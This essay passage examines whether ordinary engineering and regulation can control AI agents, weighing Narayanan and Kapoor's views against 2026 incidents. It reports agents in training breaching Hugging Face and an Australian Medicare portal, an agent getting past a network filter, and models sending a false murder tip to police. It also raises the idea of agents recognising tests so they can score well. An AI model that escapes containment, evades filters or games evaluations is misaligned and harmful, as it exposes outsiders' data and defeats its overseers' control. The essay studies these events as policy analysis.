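Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from an agent that has already started work. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Neither does an agent in a developer's own tests. In their 2025 guide, they write that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face, Anthropic and Medicare breaches all happened during training or testing, which is strong evidence against that claim as worded. They could answer that connecting a model to tools and a network is a kind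 of deployment. But a regulator who supervised AI only in hospitals, banks and other places of use would have missed all three breaches.

Critics also doubt that businesses will keep agents under tight control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to bring about much of this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. But a model can be right often enough to be profitable and still do serious harm once, and a developer that fears losing to a rival has a reason to accept that risk.

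The self-driving example also depends on harm that people can see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast it with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the companies caused and market pressure has worked badly. Breaches by AI agents fall somewhere between the two, because an intrusion leaves evidence, but the Australian government learnt of the Medicare breach from OpenAI about three months afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that countries have little reason to race each other on safety because accidents mostly hurt people nearby, as with nuclear power stations. The Medicare breach, however, crossed borders, from an American company's training run to an Australian government portal.

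Another objection is that engineering controls, like those on robots and trading programs, are designed for systems that do not react to them. The reliability measures have the same weakness, since an agent that recognised a test could score highly on all four questions without being reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that AI also helps people detect it.

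The best argument for using ordinary rules is that some ordinary engineering already assumes a clever opponent. Least privilege comes from computer security, where engineers expect intruders to study their defences and look for gaps. The objection that AI agents may work around controls is therefore strong against controls from aviation or manufacturing and weaker against those from security.

### Can developers keep AI a tool?

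A more drastic solution would be to build AI that never acts. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worried about superintelligent AI. His example was Google Maps, which shows the best route but leaves the driving to the user. A "tool AI" would likewise calculate which action best served a goal and explain its reasoning, and a person would decide whether to act on it. Karnofsky thought developers could test such systems like other software, and that the institute had neglected an obvious way to avoid the dangers it described.

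The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that useful tools tend to be turned into agents. An AI system that acts on its own saves the time and cost of having a person approve each step, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that don't. Choosing actions also makes a system better at answering questions, because it can look up missing facts, check its work with calculations, and spend longer on hard problems. Gwern concluded that a developer who wants the best tool has a reason to build an agent.

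Events have mostly supported him. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, it could only write text. In March 2023 OpenAI began connecting it to a web browser and other software, and outside programmers released Auto-GPT, which let a model generate its own series of tasks. Even Karnofsky's example has changed, since Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs cars that plan a route and drive it.

Competition will make companies want to remove the person, as Gwern argues, but laws can stop them where the stakes are high enough. Waymo needs permits, and a city can refuse to let its cars carry passengers. Doctors in most places must still sign prescriptions, however good the software that suggests them.

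Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The paper appeared more than a year before agents broke into the company's systems. Its scale runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, through models that choose which software to use, to one that writes and runs new code of its own. They oppose developing this last kind. They illustrate the value of human judgement with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing different warning systems.

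An inspector can check whether a system crosses their line without deciding whether it has goals. However, ordinary coding assistants already write and run code, so the line would now prohibit some of the most popular AI products. A milder rule could let agents run code only on sealed computers, but in July OpenAI mistakenly believed that its agents were on sealed computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a tool, but in a different sense from Karnofsky. They accept that AI systems will carry out tasks, and use the word to mean that people should remain in charge of those systems.

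### How did ordinary institutions perform in 2026?

Ordinary institutions did a good deal. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their failures, outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack, and an Australian parliamentary committee questioned both companies. Besides the FTC's investigation, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, and California sued it in November. Familiar controls might also have worked if OpenAI had used the same monitoring in its July tests that it already used elsewhere.

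Narayanan and Kapoor had discussed a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, which might ignore traffic laws or steal. They predicted that its owners would shut it down at once and redesign it. They also expected that agents trained over long periods to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous". The July agents were both ineffective and dangerous, since their attack on Hugging Face did not help them on their test but exposed a company's private data.

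The developers did stop some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its newest models for release. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although they came after the harm.

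The next failure fits it less well. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. In October, Engadget reports, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. If control without alignment were not particularly hard, two of the richest AI developers would probably have managed it by then. They may have moved too fast to do it properly, but the critics had also warned about the incentive to hurry.

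None of this was a catastrophe. In talk slides published in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summed up the world's readiness for catastrophic AI risks as "We have work to do but we're on track". He and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that further observation could show whether the risk is real. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. The 2026 incidents are observations of this kind, though they provide little evidence about whether agents would ever seek power for its own sake.

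Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens those not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. This test gives surprising results when applied to these events.

| Measure | Comes before evidence of harm? | Burdens those not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | No | No | No |
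| Liability for developers that omit safeguards | No | Only if a user ordered the harm | No |
| Licence to publish a powerful model | Usually | Yes, if the fear is misuse | Not if legislators pass it |
| Emergency order to halt a developer's training | Not after a breach | Not if its own agents broke out | Yes |

Their objection to restricting developers is based mainly on cases of misuse. For harm that nobody ordered, rules on how a developer trains and contains its agents are, by their own test, much closer to ordinary regulation, like the safety conditions governments have long set for mines, aircraft and chemical plants. They could support such rules without giving up their view of AI.

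Both companies chose to pause. No federal law required it, and the FTC generally has to bring a case before it can make a company change its practices. A developer with the same failures could probably have kept training for months.
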